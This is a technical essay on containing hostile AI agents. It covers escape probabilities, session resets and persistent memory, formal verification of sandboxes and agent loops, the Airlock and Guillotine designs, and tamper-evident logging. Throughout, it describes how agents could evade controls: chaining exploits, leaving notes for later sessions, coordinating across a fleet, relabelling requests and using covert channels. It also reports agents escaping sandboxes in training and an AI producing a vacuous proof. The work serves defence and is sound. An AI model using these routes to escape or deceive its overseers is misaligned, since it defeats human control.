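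Some real escapes seem to take several steps. Prasakis describes an OpenAI agent system that used a chain of vulnerabilities to get out of its sandbox and reach the internet. Resets only postpone such an escape. *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity* (2014) examines attackers who need several consecutive successes against a system that keeps changing, and compares them to someone flipping a coin until they get ten heads in a row. Such attackers will eventually succeed, so the useful measure is the average time they take. In our example, 8-hour sessions raise that average from 30 hours of running time to about 166, and one-hour sessions raise it to about 6,500.

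Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells time-limited sessions for agents. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each user session gets its own microVM, which the service destroys afterwards along with everything in its memory. AWS ends a session after 15 idle minutes or 8 hours in total. Classmethod reports that a newer option lets a session run continuously for 14 days. If an escape required three successive steps averaging 100 hours each, an agent would escape about 65% of the time in one 14-day session, but only about 0.3% of the time in two weeks of 8-hour sessions.

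These figures assume that the agent starts from scratch after each reset. AWS also offers a memory service that keeps context between sessions, and Classmethod describes storage that survives a restart. Users want these features because without them the agent has to reread the project each session. A hostile agent could use them to leave notes for later sessions, and the coding agent could hide such notes in the repository. If the notes let each session resume where the previous one stopped, ten 8-hour runs amount to one 80-hour run and the risk returns to 99%. To benefit from a reset, the operator has to discard or inspect whatever the agent wrote and replace any credentials it could have copied.

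### What breaks the model

Agents that run at the same time can also pool their progress. If ten agents share every discovery, and each can use what the others find, they complete each step ten times as fast as one agent. They then have a 99% chance of escaping within 8 hours, compared with 38% if they work alone. Operators can restrict contact between agents, but many tasks depend on it. Chhabra and colleagues cite an experiment in which restricting interaction reduced agents' exposure to malicious prompts spreading between them but made collaboration less efficient.

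Switching to a stronger model can raise λ overnight, even if the sandbox stays the same. If λ rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the risk in one 8-hour session grows from 0.8% to 7.7%. In the three-step case, if the rate of each step rises from 0.01 to 0.1 per hour, the risk per session grows from 0.008% to 4.7%, almost 600 times as much. Defences that rely on several slow steps benefit most from short sessions, but they also weaken the most when the attacker gets faster. The operator therefore has to repeat the test whenever the model or the sandbox changes.

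Every copy of a sandbox also has the same flaws. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 0.8% chance of escape, about eight will escape, and at least one almost certainly will. If instead there is a 0.8% chance that the sandbox has a flaw every agent will find, the expected number of escapes is still eight, but usually none escape, and occasionally all 1,000 do. An operator who has planned for eight escapes a day could go months without one and then be unable to respond to 1,000 at once. Fresh copies don't help, since each has the same flaw. Running agents in sandboxes of different designs limits this risk. So does following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least common mechanism", which is to minimise the machinery that all users depend on.

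Finally, the harm may be complete before anyone can react. An agent with an open connection can copy a password in well under a second, so an alarm that relies on a person to respond won't stop it. The owner can limit the damage by changing the password before anyone uses it, but medical records can't be changed this way.

*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) gives two benefits of delaying an attack: human attackers sometimes give up, and the defender is more likely to detect them. An agent doesn't get bored, and the operator pays for its computing time, so delay without detection is worth much less against agents than against people.

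### Choosing between delay and a guarantee

Best-effort containment is a reasonable choice when the expected damage is small compared with the value of the work. The expected number of escapes is λNT, so if the blast radius would cost B to repair, the expected loss is at most about λNTB. At λ = 0.001, an 8-hour session with a $5,000 blast radius has an expected loss of $40. An operator might well accept that rather than spend months on a proof or give up the agent. With a $50 million blast radius, the expected loss is $400,000, and the operator should reduce the agent's access before working on its sandbox.

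This calculation is a sound basis for deployment only if the operator has a tested upper limit on λ for the current model and counts every agent in the fleet. Something outside the agents' reach must detect attempts, and a person or an automated system must be able to stop all the agents at once, at any hour, before they do serious harm. If the estimate depends on resets, sessions must also be short and separate.

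A guarantee is necessary when a single escape would cause fast, irreversible harm. It is also necessary if the harm would leave no trace, as with a slow leak through a covert channel, because D then has no upper limit. Very large fleets may also need a guarantee, since no feasible test could show that λ is low enough. If no suitable guarantee exists, the operator has to withhold the access that makes the harm possible.

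The coding agent's developer can use both standards. If the project is open source and the sandbox holds no passwords, the agent can steal very little, and one-hour sessions in a microVM with an alarm are probably enough. But thousands of computers may install a published package within minutes, so the developer needs the supervisor to guarantee that the agent can't publish anything without approval.

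## What proofs about sandbox software cover

A supervisor that must not publish packages without approval is reliable only if its code follows that rule whatever the agent does. A machine-checked proof can show that it does for every possible request. A program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof, which is written in a formal language.

### How a proof connects a rule to code

A proof needs a specification, which defines what the software may do, and a model, which describes mathematically what the software does. It also rests on assumptions about everything outside the model, such as that a memory cell keeps its value until a program changes it. The proof shows that the code refines the specification, meaning that it never does anything the specification forbids.

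A common method, which Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, also use, is to match the states of the code with the states of the specification. Let R be the set of matching pairs (S, s), where S is a state of the specification and s a state of the code. The two starting states must match, and for every pair in R:

if the code can go from s to s′, the specification allows a step from S to some S′ with (S′, s′) in R

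By induction, every run of the code then corresponds to a run that the specification allows.

Suppose the specification records only whether a person has approved the next release. It allows publishing only in the "approved" state, and publishing changes the state to "not approved". The code keeps a list of approvals, and R matches "approved" with a list of one entry and "not approved" with an empty list. If the programmer forgot to delete the entry after publishing, the list would still have one entry when the specification had moved to "not approved". R doesn't match those states, so the proof would fail and reveal a flaw that would let the agent publish twice on one approval.

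The proof can't show that the specification is missing a rule. If the specification doesn't tie an approval to a particular version of the package, the agent can get a harmless version approved and publish a different one, and the proof will still succeed.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system kernel reduced to a few essential functions). File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes refinement proofs that link an abstract specification to a more detailed design, and that design to the C code. Automatic tools then prove that the compiled program behaves as the C code does, so the operator doesn't have to trust the compiler.

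These proofs establish functional correctness, meaning the kernel does exactly what its specification describes. The specification itself could be insecure, so the team also proved security properties. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists three: a program can't change data without authorisation (integrity), learn other programs' information without authorisation (confidentiality, proved as noninterference), or interfere with their access to resources (availability). All three depend on how the operator sets up the system, because seL4 won't protect two programs from each other if the operator has given one write access to the other. Coverage also varies by processor. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm only in 2026, according to the Foundation's *seL4 News*.

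Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, counted 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in the original kernel. The first proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) reports that this proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs depend on about 340 lines of Arm assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code being correct. The start-up code runs before the proofs begin to apply. The processor, including its caches, must also work as modelled. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, and Heiser adds that the verification currently applies only to a kernel running on a single processor core.

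The proof also assumes that devices able to write directly to memory, such as many network cards and disks, do not misuse that ability. Operators can restrict these devices with a hardware unit called an IOMMU. But according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel takes the IOMMU into account, so the proof does not cover that restriction.

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would predict 10 to 30 in the 10,000 lines that the proofs now cover. This record is self-reported, but the code and proofs are public, and nobody at a 2021 hacking conference managed to compromise a drone running seL4. Since 2009, developers have found small defects in every class of code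 that the proofs leave out.

Some of those defects were serious. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical flaw that let a program crash the whole system on some older Arm processors. It affected verified versions too, because it was in cache-handling code that the proofs assume to be correct. Another critical flaw, which affected only unverified versions on Intel-compatible processors, let a virtual machine escape and run code with the kernel's privileges.

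The virtual machine escape matters more for the coding agent, because the agent needs Linux tools that seL4 doesn't provide. An operator would have to run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, and nobody has verified seL4's support for virtual machines on Intel-compatible servers. Verified Arm versions can run virtual machines, but all of them must share one core. An agent inside the virtual machine could not have escaped alone, because the escape also required action by the program that manages the virtual machine.

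### Two proofs for WebAssembly

An operator can also isolate a program without giving it its own kernel. Browsers and some cloud services do this with WebAssembly, or Wasm, a compact code format in which each program has a separate region of memory. A compiler translates the Wasm into machine code and inserts checks to keep the program inside its region. It then optimises the code, moving some checks and removing others that seem unnecessary. Johnson writes in *Research Statement* that mistakes at this stage have caused severe vulnerabilities in industrial compilers.

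Johnson and colleagues built VeriWasm (2021) to check the machine code that a compiler produces from Wasm. Checking that a whole program stays within its memory region is hard, so VeriWasm uses Wasm's regular structure to divide the problem into many small checks on individual parts of the code, which a computer can complete in seconds without human help. If the code passes them all, the program is confined to its region, and the operator doesn't have to trust the compiler. Fastly, a cloud company, used VeriWasm on its production platform to check that one customer's code could not reach another's memory. The same check would work on code from a hostile agent.

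To open a file or a connection, a sandboxed program has to call the runtime, the software that passes its requests to the kernel. VeriWasm doesn't check the runtime. Suppose a program has 65,536 bytes of memory and requests 4,096 bytes of a file, to be placed starting at byte 65,000. Only 536 bytes fit. If the runtime forwards the request unchecked, the kernel may write the other 3,560 bytes into memory outside the sandbox. VeriWasm's result would still be true, because the program's own instructions never left their region, but the isolation would have failed. A runtime that opens the wrong file can do as much damage without any memory error.

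WaVe (2023), also by Johnson and colleagues, is a runtime with a proof that it prevents both problems. For a request to place n bytes at position b in a memory of m bytes, isolation requires:

0 ≤ b and b + n ≤ m

WaVe's proof shows that the runtime preserves memory isolation for every request and correctly restricts each program's access to files and the network. To keep the proof manageable, its specification covers only the kernel behavior that a program can observe. For example, it includes that a read may write up to n bytes starting at address b, but not how the kernel stores files. The operator still has to trust the kernel, because if a faulty kernel wrote one byte more than requested, the sandbox would leak even though WaVe's proof remained valid.

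The two tools suit code that the agent writes and runs as a test, if the language compiles to Wasm. Any part of the developer's toolchain that doesn't compile to Wasm, perhaps the package manager, would need a different sandbox.

### A verified agent framework

A supervisor also has to control larger actions, such as using a tool or reading a document. Moon and Varshney verified this layer in PocketFlow, a small open-source framework that carries out the actions a model chooses. They produced a Dafny version of its dispatch loop, the code that performs one action after another. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and its compiler turned the verified version into ordinary Python.

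The loop accepts requests only through a typed action boundary. A model can output any text, but a small piece of code must turn that text into a value of a fixed type before it reaches the loop. In PocketFlow, the type has four kinds of action, and the loop cannot receive anything else.

Moon and Varshney proved three rules about what happens next. The loop reads a file only if its path starts with the path of the workspace folder. It calls only tools that are on an allowlist, and it stops after a fixed number of steps. When a request breaks a rule, the loop does nothing. If A is the set of possible actions and Π the policy, the theorem has this form:

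for every sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … of actions in A, and every step i: Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds

Here sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ are the states before and after the step, and eᵢ is its effect on the outside world.

The proof leaves the model's internal workings unspecified and assumes only that it may return any action in A at any time. The theorem therefore covers every sequence of these actions, including any that a more capable model might choose, whatever its motives.

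Moon and Varshney rank this kind of guarantee above sandboxing, which they class as supported only by testing. That classification is fair for the production sandboxes they name, such as Docker and Firecracker, but they overlook WaVe and seL4. Their own guarantee also needs a sandbox underneath it, because it holds only if every effect passes through the verified loop, and a flaw in Python, the operating system or the hardware could let an agent bypass that loop. They recommend using the verified loop and a sandbox together.

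The rule about files concerns only the text of the path. The proof doesn't model the operating system, which can resolve a path that starts in the workspace to a file somewhere else, for example through a link.

For the coding agent, the shell is the greatest difficulty because it runs any command the agent types. If the allowlist includes a shell, the proof guarantees only that the agent used an approved tool, not what the command did. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this and advise framework designers to keep the set of actions narrow. The developer could add a separate "publish" action and prove that it always requires approval. But the agent could still publish without approval if it could do so from the shell, so the sandbox would have to keep the publishing credentials inaccessible to the agent.

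### CaMeL and the hostile planner

CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), offers a different guarantee, which protects an honest model from hostile data. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that calls tools. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted text. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks both against a policy before every tool call.

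Suppose a user asks for a report to be sent to the address in the meeting notes, and an attacker has written "also delete the calendar" in those notes. That sentence never reaches the planning model, so the program has no step that deletes anything. The attacker could still cause the second model to extract the wrong address. But the interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted document, and a suitable policy will block the message or require the user's approval.

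AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with the guarantee in force, while an undefended system completed 84%.

Most of the guarantee disappears if the planning model is hostile. CaMeL prevents untrusted data from changing the plan, but a hostile planner can write a harmful plan from the start. The interpreter would still enforce its policies, so it could stop a confidential report from going to anyone not permitted to read it. However, a policy that trusts addresses from the user's request would probably also trust an address the planner invented, because the interpreter receives the request only through the planner's program. To contain a hostile planner, the policies would have to come from somewhere else and cover every harmful tool call, much as in Moon and Varshney's approach.

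Coding work is also a poor fit for this separation, because the agent usually has to read an error message, which may contain a stranger's text, before it can decide what to do next.

### Attacks on the assumptions

All of these proofs are about models, and attackers can exploit differences between a model and the real machine. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) therefore argues that a proof alone can't establish that a deployed system is secure. For example, the Rowhammer attack changes memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Proofs about software remain valid, but the attack breaks the assumption that only a write to a cell can change it. Spectre, an attack on processors, exploits work that a processor does early on a guess that it will be needed. Before 2018, a careful researcher could have proved that a short piece of code left no traces in certain parts of the cache,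 and been wrong about most modern processors. Models can now include this effect, but nobody knows which processor feature will have to be added next.

Murray and van Oorschot also compare lists of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. They found thousands of web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the seL4 project explains that its proofs don't guarantee this. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it.

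The usual argument for proving sandbox software correct is that a proof narrows the search for flaws. Gerwin Klein, who led the original proof of the seL4 kernel, said that it takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. The proof also rules out whole classes of error, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The seL4 Foundation cites independent evidence from CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Researchers spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code. Its middle stages had none of the bugs they found in every other compiler they tested.

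I think the reply is right about where defenders should look, and seL4's developers have since followed its advice. For version 17, they audited the parts of verified versions that the proofs don't cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems. But attackers can read the same list of assumptions, so the list helps defenders only if they search the uncovered code before attackers do.

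A wrong specification is harder to guard against, because it doesn't show up in a list of assumptions. As Heiser points out, people's expectations of a system are informal, so nobody can prove that a specification captures all of them. It helps to prove further properties of the specification, as the seL4 team did in its security proofs, but each property is itself a specification that someone has to get right.

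### The cost of a proof

Heiser's figures for the first seL4 proof work out to about 770 lines of C per person-year. He also reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times as large, the same method would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years.

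Software is easier to verify when it is divided into separate parts. In the ideal case, verifying ten equal parts takes a tenth of the effort of verifying one large program, although the parts usually need more specification in total. Heiser describes an operating system built on seL4 in which most components have fewer than 500 lines, and early trials suggest that automated tools can verify components of this size. A supervisor built the same way, with one small program for files and another for publishing, would be a realistic target for verification.

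AI may further reduce the effort these proofs take. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, a July 2026 draft, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod write that each major success in specifying and verifying real systems has taken a substantial group many years. They see promise in AI-written proofs because a small checker that uses no AI can verify them, so, as with proof-carrying code, the operator doesn't have to trust the proof's author.

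Moon and Varshney's verification of PocketFlow is an early example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification and proof, then repaired the proof when the Dafny verifier rejected it. Moon and Varshney tried this on two small agents, in four runs that used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Dafny then checked each path through an agent's program in at most 2.5 seconds.

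The checker can't determine whether an AI has proved anything useful. An AI that sees the code might write a specification that just describes what the code already does. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the AI while it wrote the safety property. They also tried letting it see the code, in a test on an agent that retrieves documents from an approved list. Their template for the property had a list for tool calls but none for documents. With the code hidden, the AI treated each document as a tool call and proved that all of them were approved. With the code visible, it left the list empty because it noticed that the template didn't fit. "Every tool call is approved" was then true only because there were no calls in the list, and no rule covered the documents. Dafny accepted this proof, which also passed all three checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch bad specifications.

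That failure seems to have been accidental, but a hostile AI could cause the same failure deliberately. A person therefore still has to write the specification or read it closely. This is feasible for a boundary with four actions, but Moon and Varshney have yet to try their method on frameworks with dozens of actions. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod note that even for C, no specification language is nearly as well established as C itself. They estimate that building the missing foundations would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

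## Hardware that separates the agent from its supervisor

A proof about a supervisor's code holds only if the code runs as written. If a hostile agent takes over the operating system the supervisor runs on, it can rewrite the supervisor's policy, read its passwords or stop it, and the proof no longer applies. The operator therefore also has to isolate the supervisor from the agent.

The supervisor usually runs on the host, so an agent that escapes from its container or virtual machine (VM) can attack it. Putting the agent and the supervisor in one confidential VM protects both from the host, but then the agent only has to take over that VM's kernel to control the supervisor. Abdollahi and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Microsoft, designed Airlock to avoid both problems by running the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential VMs on the same computer. One of their reasons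 was OpenAI's October 2026 report *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which they say describes agents escaping from several kinds of sandbox during training.

### How a confidential VM keeps the host out

The hypervisor decides which physical memory an ordinary VM uses and can read all of that memory. Airlock uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in which the processor assigns memory to separate "worlds". The host's operating system and hypervisor run in one world. Confidential VMs run in another, and the host can't read or change their memory. A small piece of trusted firmware tracks which memory belongs to which confidential VM.

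*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) calls for isolation that keeps an agent's computation private even on a compromised cloud. Airlock uses the same isolation mainly to protect the supervisor, in case the agent and the host work together against it.

Confidential VMs normally rely on the host for network and disk access, and exchange data with it through shared memory. Airlock prevents the agent's VM from doing this. The firmware gives the agent's VM and the supervisor's VM a region of memory that nothing else can access, removes any memory that the agent's VM shares with the host, and blocks further sharing. The agent's VM reaches the outside through two devices, one for network connections and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's VM. Abdollahi and colleagues also extended the firmware so that either VM can signal the other that a message is waiting, without involving the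 host.

### Following a network request

When the coding agent tries to contact its model provider, a small program in its VM called the broker intercepts the request. The broker comes from OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, which Abdollahi and colleagues adapted. The broker passes the request to a driver, which writes it into the shared memory and signals the supervisor's VM. The supervisor checks the destination and the HTTP method (which distinguishes, for example, fetching from uploading) against the user's network policy. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection from its own network card and relays data in both directions.

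A hostile agent can replace the broker and the driver, because both run in its VM. It gains little from this, since the supervisor treats everything from that VM as untrusted and checks forged and genuine requests the same way. The agent also can't open connections to the supervisor's programs, because those programs start every connection between the two VMs.

This helps with the shell, which limited Moon and Varshney's proof about PocketFlow. Under Airlock, a shell command can do anything inside the agent's VM, but its network traffic still has to go through the supervisor. The developer could allow downloads from the package registry but block uploads, which would stop the agent from publishing there no matter which program it used.

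The agent also never holds real credentials. It has fake ones, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved destinations. A credential can still leak if the destination repeats it in a reply, as a badly configured server might. To reduce this risk, Abdollahi and colleagues suggest public-key credentials, which let the supervisor prove that it holds a secret without sending it.

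### Following a file request

The agent's entire file system is on a disk that the supervisor's VM controls. When the agent opens a source file, its kernel writes a request into the shared memory and reserves space there for the reply. A file server in the supervisor's VM uses a policy engine to check whether the user's rules allow that path, then either denies the request or writes the file's contents into the reserved space. The server looks up the path itself and does not follow links that lead out of the directory it shares with the agent. Moon and Varshney's rule could not exclude such links.

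The rules that apply to a file request depend on which account made it, and the agent's own kernel supplies that information. The user's policy covers the agent's account, while Airlock's built-in rules cover root, the administrator account. An agent that controls its kernel could presumably label its requests as root's, and then only the built-in rules would restrict it. The developer can avoid relying on this distinction by keeping anything the agent must not touch out of the shared directory.

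### Checking the setup from outside

Attestation lets a company whose website receives requests from the agent check whether Airlock is really running. When a confidential VM starts, the firmware calculates a hash of its contents, including the kernel and start-up settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. Each VM has a policy that identifies the other by its hash, and the firmware connects the two only if both policies agree and the hashes match the ones it calculated. After that, neither VM nor the host can change the policies.

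The firmware can then issue a signed token that contains these measurements and a fresh value, so nobody can pass off an old token as new. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that checks whether a request came from an agent confined under a known policy.

A valid token doesn't show that the supervisor is still sound. If the agent exploits a flaw in the supervisor an hour after startup, the hash of the supervisor's initial contents stays the same. The checker must also know which hash to expect and have some reason to trust the software that produces it.

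### A log the agent can't rewrite

The supervisor's VM logs the agent's connections and file accesses. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so if dᵢ is the new information in record i and H is the hash function, then:

rᵢ = (i, dᵢ, H(rᵢ₋₁))

If someone changes record 5, its hash no longer matches the one in record 6. They can fix record 6, but then record 7 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. An attacker who controlled the supervisor's VM could recalculate the whole chain, so Airlock also sends the records, every two seconds by default, to an outside append-only ledger, Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger. Airlock adds a record every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so that a checker can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

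The supervisor can't undo a network connection once it has left the computer, so each new encrypted web connection waits until the outside ledger has confirmed a record of it. File accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups don't wait, so an agent that took over the supervisor's VM could erase records of them, but only from the last few seconds. It could also write anything it liked in the log from then on.

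This evidence is less detailed than a recording. The log contains a connection's destination but not what the agent sent, and it combines all the reads and writes of an open file into one entry. In the Claude Cowork case, the log would have shown an ordinary connection to Anthropic.

### The four guarantees and their conditions

Abdollahi and colleagues state four guarantees:

- File and network requests that go through Airlock's two devices stay subject to the policy, even after the agent has taken over its own VM.
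- The agent can't directly read the credentials in the supervisor's VM, and the supervisor uses them only for requests that the policy allows.
- The host can't read or alter the traffic between the two VMs, or impersonate either of them.
- The agent can't prevent or alter the log, and earlier entries survive even if the supervisor's VM is later compromised.

The first guarantee covers only what passes "through Airlock's two devices", which limits it considerably. If the agent breaks out into the host, it may find another route to the network that no policy covers. Abdollahi and colleagues allow for this and promise only that the agent would not have the user's credentials, though it would still have the source code it was working on.

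The interface the agent can attack is small, but the trusted computing base includes the processor, its firmware, and everything in the supervisor's VM: a complete Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy engines, the file server and the logging service. Airlock adds or changes about 12,600 lines of code, roughly three-quarters of them in the firmware or the supervisor's VM. Verifying that part at the pace of the first seL4 proof would take about 12 person-years and leave Linux unverified. Abdollahi and colleagues defend the guarantees with a written security analysis, not a machine-checked proof.

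The guarantees do not cover physical attacks, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent or misuse of services that the agent may contact. They also do not cover some timing and covert channels. The agent's VM still contacts the host when it reads certain device settings, and a cooperating host could extract information from the values or their timing. The VM and the host could also communicate through their load on the shared processor. Hiding signals between the VMs from the host requires a newer interrupt controller, the chip component that delivers them. With the version on the test board, the host can see that a signal is being sent.

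### What an unmodified agent can still do

Airlock's two devices behave like standard Linux ones, so existing agents should run without changes. Abdollahi and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and say that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run too. The coding agent keeps its shell, compiler and package manager, and can start other agents inside its VM. This makes Airlock much less restrictive than a framework that permits four actions.

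A hostile agent can use the same freedom to delete or sabotage any file it is allowed to write to, and to put confidential code in its messages to the model provider. A policy that checked only the destination and method would also have allowed the Claude Cowork upload, so the supervisor would need a stricter rule like the one Anthropic adopted.

### What the prototype showed

When Abdollahi and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody sold a processor with Arm CCA. They checked that the software worked in QEMU, an emulator that reproduces Arm's confidential-computing features but not their speed. They measured performance on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost computer board that lacks those features and imitates them in software, so the timings are approximate. The evaluation didn't include any attempt to break through the boundary.

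One test timed a signal and its reply between the two VMs. Over 50,000 rounds, the median time was 38.5 microseconds through the host and 9.9 microseconds with Airlock's firmware. The test compared two ways of connecting separate VMs, so it doesn't show that Airlock is faster than an ordinary sandbox.

The network test compared Airlock with two programs communicating inside the same VM. An exchange of 64-byte messages took 30.9 microseconds with Airlock and 35.3 without it, so Airlock was 12% faster. The two were about equal at one kilobyte, and at 256 kilobytes Airlock took more than twice as long. Its throughput was 51–70% lower. Even its lowest throughput, 4.1 gigabits per second, was above the 2.5 gigabits that the board's network card can carry, so this loss would hardly affect internet traffic from that board. It could slow traffic on a server with a faster card.

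The paper's abstract reports a loss of under 15% for both file performance and the latency of small messages. The detailed results show no such loss for the smallest messages, which were faster. For files, the figure is right for most operations but leaves out writes that a program forces onto the disk one at a time:

| File operation | Cost compared with direct disk access |
|---|---|
| Reads from memory (cached) | Within 1% |
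| Writes to memory (cached) | No measurable difference |
| Direct reads from disk | 3–6% lower throughput |
| Direct writes, 1 megabyte each | 10% lower throughput |
| Direct writes, 4 kilobytes each | 13% lower throughput, 14% longer wait |
| 4-kilobyte writes, each forced to disk | 35% lower throughput, wait 2.5 times as long |

Databases often force writes to disk so that they survive a power cut. The difference would rarely affect a coding agent that mostly reads and edits source files, but it might affect one that tests database software.

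Encrypting the disk and protecting it against the restoration of an old copy caused a far larger slowdown on this board. In a separate test, direct reads fell from 112 to 14 megabytes per second with that protection, with or without Airlock. Abdollahi and colleagues attribute the drop to the board's lack of encryption hardware.

They also gave OpenClaw 12 tasks, six times each with and without Airlock, using the model GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. The average time per task rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Time spent on the local computer rose 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but the agent spent most of each task waiting for the model. Adding the log brought the average to 95.0 seconds, 11% above the original. Nearly all of that increase came from the pause of about a quarter of a second before each new encrypted connection.

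The small overall slowdown is plausible for agents that rely on a remote model, but the exact percentage is uncertain. The disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock because the agent happened to take fewer steps, although its local work took longer. The agent's VM had two virtual processors and 2 gigabytes of memory with Airlock, compared with three processors and 3 gigabytes for the single VM used without it, which may explain part of the slowdown. Abdollahi and colleagues didn't check the agent's answers, so the test doesn't show whether separation affects how many tasks the agent completes.

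### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a stricter separation for AI models that could threaten humanity. It would confine the model itself, in the data centre where it runs, whereas Airlock confines the agent's programs and reaches the model over the network. Guillotine is intended for companies whose models regulators consider dangerous enough to require it, not for a developer with a coding agent.

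Guillotine would run the model and the hypervisor on different processor cores. Each group of cores would have its own caches and main memory, and no wiring would connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. This would remove many side channels, because the two would share no cache where the model could measure traces of the hypervisor's activity. To use a network or storage device, the model would write a request into a small area of shared memory, and a hypervisor core would carry out or refuse the request. The hypervisor could also pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, and prevent the model from adding new executable code.

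Airlock's supervisor can see the requests that leave the agent's VM but not the computations inside it, because that VM is confidential too. An operator who wants to inspect a model's internal workings for signs of deception would need something closer to Guillotine.

If software isolation fails, Guillotine relies on physical measures. It has six levels of isolation. At the first three, the machine stays on while the hypervisor gives the model normal access, restricted access or none. The fourth switches off all the cores and disconnects the cables, the fifth damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the equipment with fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse. The hypervisor and the administrators' console regularly exchange signals, and the system goes to the fourth level if either stops receiving them.

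Seven administrators control the console. Any three can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to relax it. A model that had manipulated four of them could not relax its restrictions, and the other three could still tighten them. However, three mistaken or manipulated administrators can shut down a model that has done nothing wrong.

Using these measures in time depends on a detector that recognises dangerous behaviour. Mickens and colleagues include this detector in the trusted computing base but treat it as a black box and only sketch how it might work. Guillotine therefore leaves open the problem of detecting deception, as Babcock and colleagues' tripwires did in 2017. Mickens and colleagues also say that the hypervisor should have a formal proof, as seL4 does, and that laws should require its use and offer companies reduced liability in return.

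Nobody appears to have built Guillotine. The workshop paper presents it as one research direction and contains no prototype or measurements. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, also described it as a proposed set of enforcement mechanisms. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Mickens recalled that some people had dismissed such work a year earlier as guarding against science fiction. He described his group's paper, evidently the Guillotine paper, as a way to make sandbox escapes "more difficult", which is a best-effort aim.

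### What separation adds to an ordinary VM

An operator can get some of Airlock's benefits from an ordinary VM. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a microVM for agents, designed on the assumption that the attacker controls everything inside it. The system keeps the keys outside the VM, sends each one only to destinations the user has chosen, and signs its records. As long as the agent stays in its VM, this protects the keys about as well as Airlock does. But the design also assumes the attacker doesn't control the host, where the signing program runs. If the agent escapes from the microVM, it can attack that program. Under Airlock, the supervisor, the keys and the earlier log entries would still be protected after such an escape.

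The main objection is that processors have flaws too. Mickens and colleagues cite Foreshadow-NG, a 2018 attack in which a VM could read data belonging to the hypervisor or other VMs through traces in the processor's cache. It grew out of an attack on SGX, an earlier Intel technology for confidential computing that was designed to keep such data private. Airlock's two VMs share a processor, so a similar flaw in an Arm chip could expose the real credentials without the agent breaking the supervisor's software. Every computer with that chip would have the same flaw, and the manufacturer might not be able to fix it with an update. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude hardware failures from their guarantees.

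The usual argument for hardware separation is that it leaves the agent fewer places to attack. To reach a supervisor on the host, an agent in an ordinary VM can exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, in the programs that imitate devices or in the processor. Under Airlock, a flaw in the hypervisor or the device programs is not enough, and the agent needs one in the processor, the firmware or the software that handles its requests in the supervisor's VM. Many attacks on confidential VMs also begin with control of the host, and an agent with that control would already have escaped an ordinary VM.

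This reply makes a good case that Airlock is stronger than an ordinary VM, even on imperfect hardware. It doesn't show that the guarantees will hold on a particular chip, and no test on an emulator or an imitation could. How much the improvement matters also depends on how often agents escape ordinary VMs.

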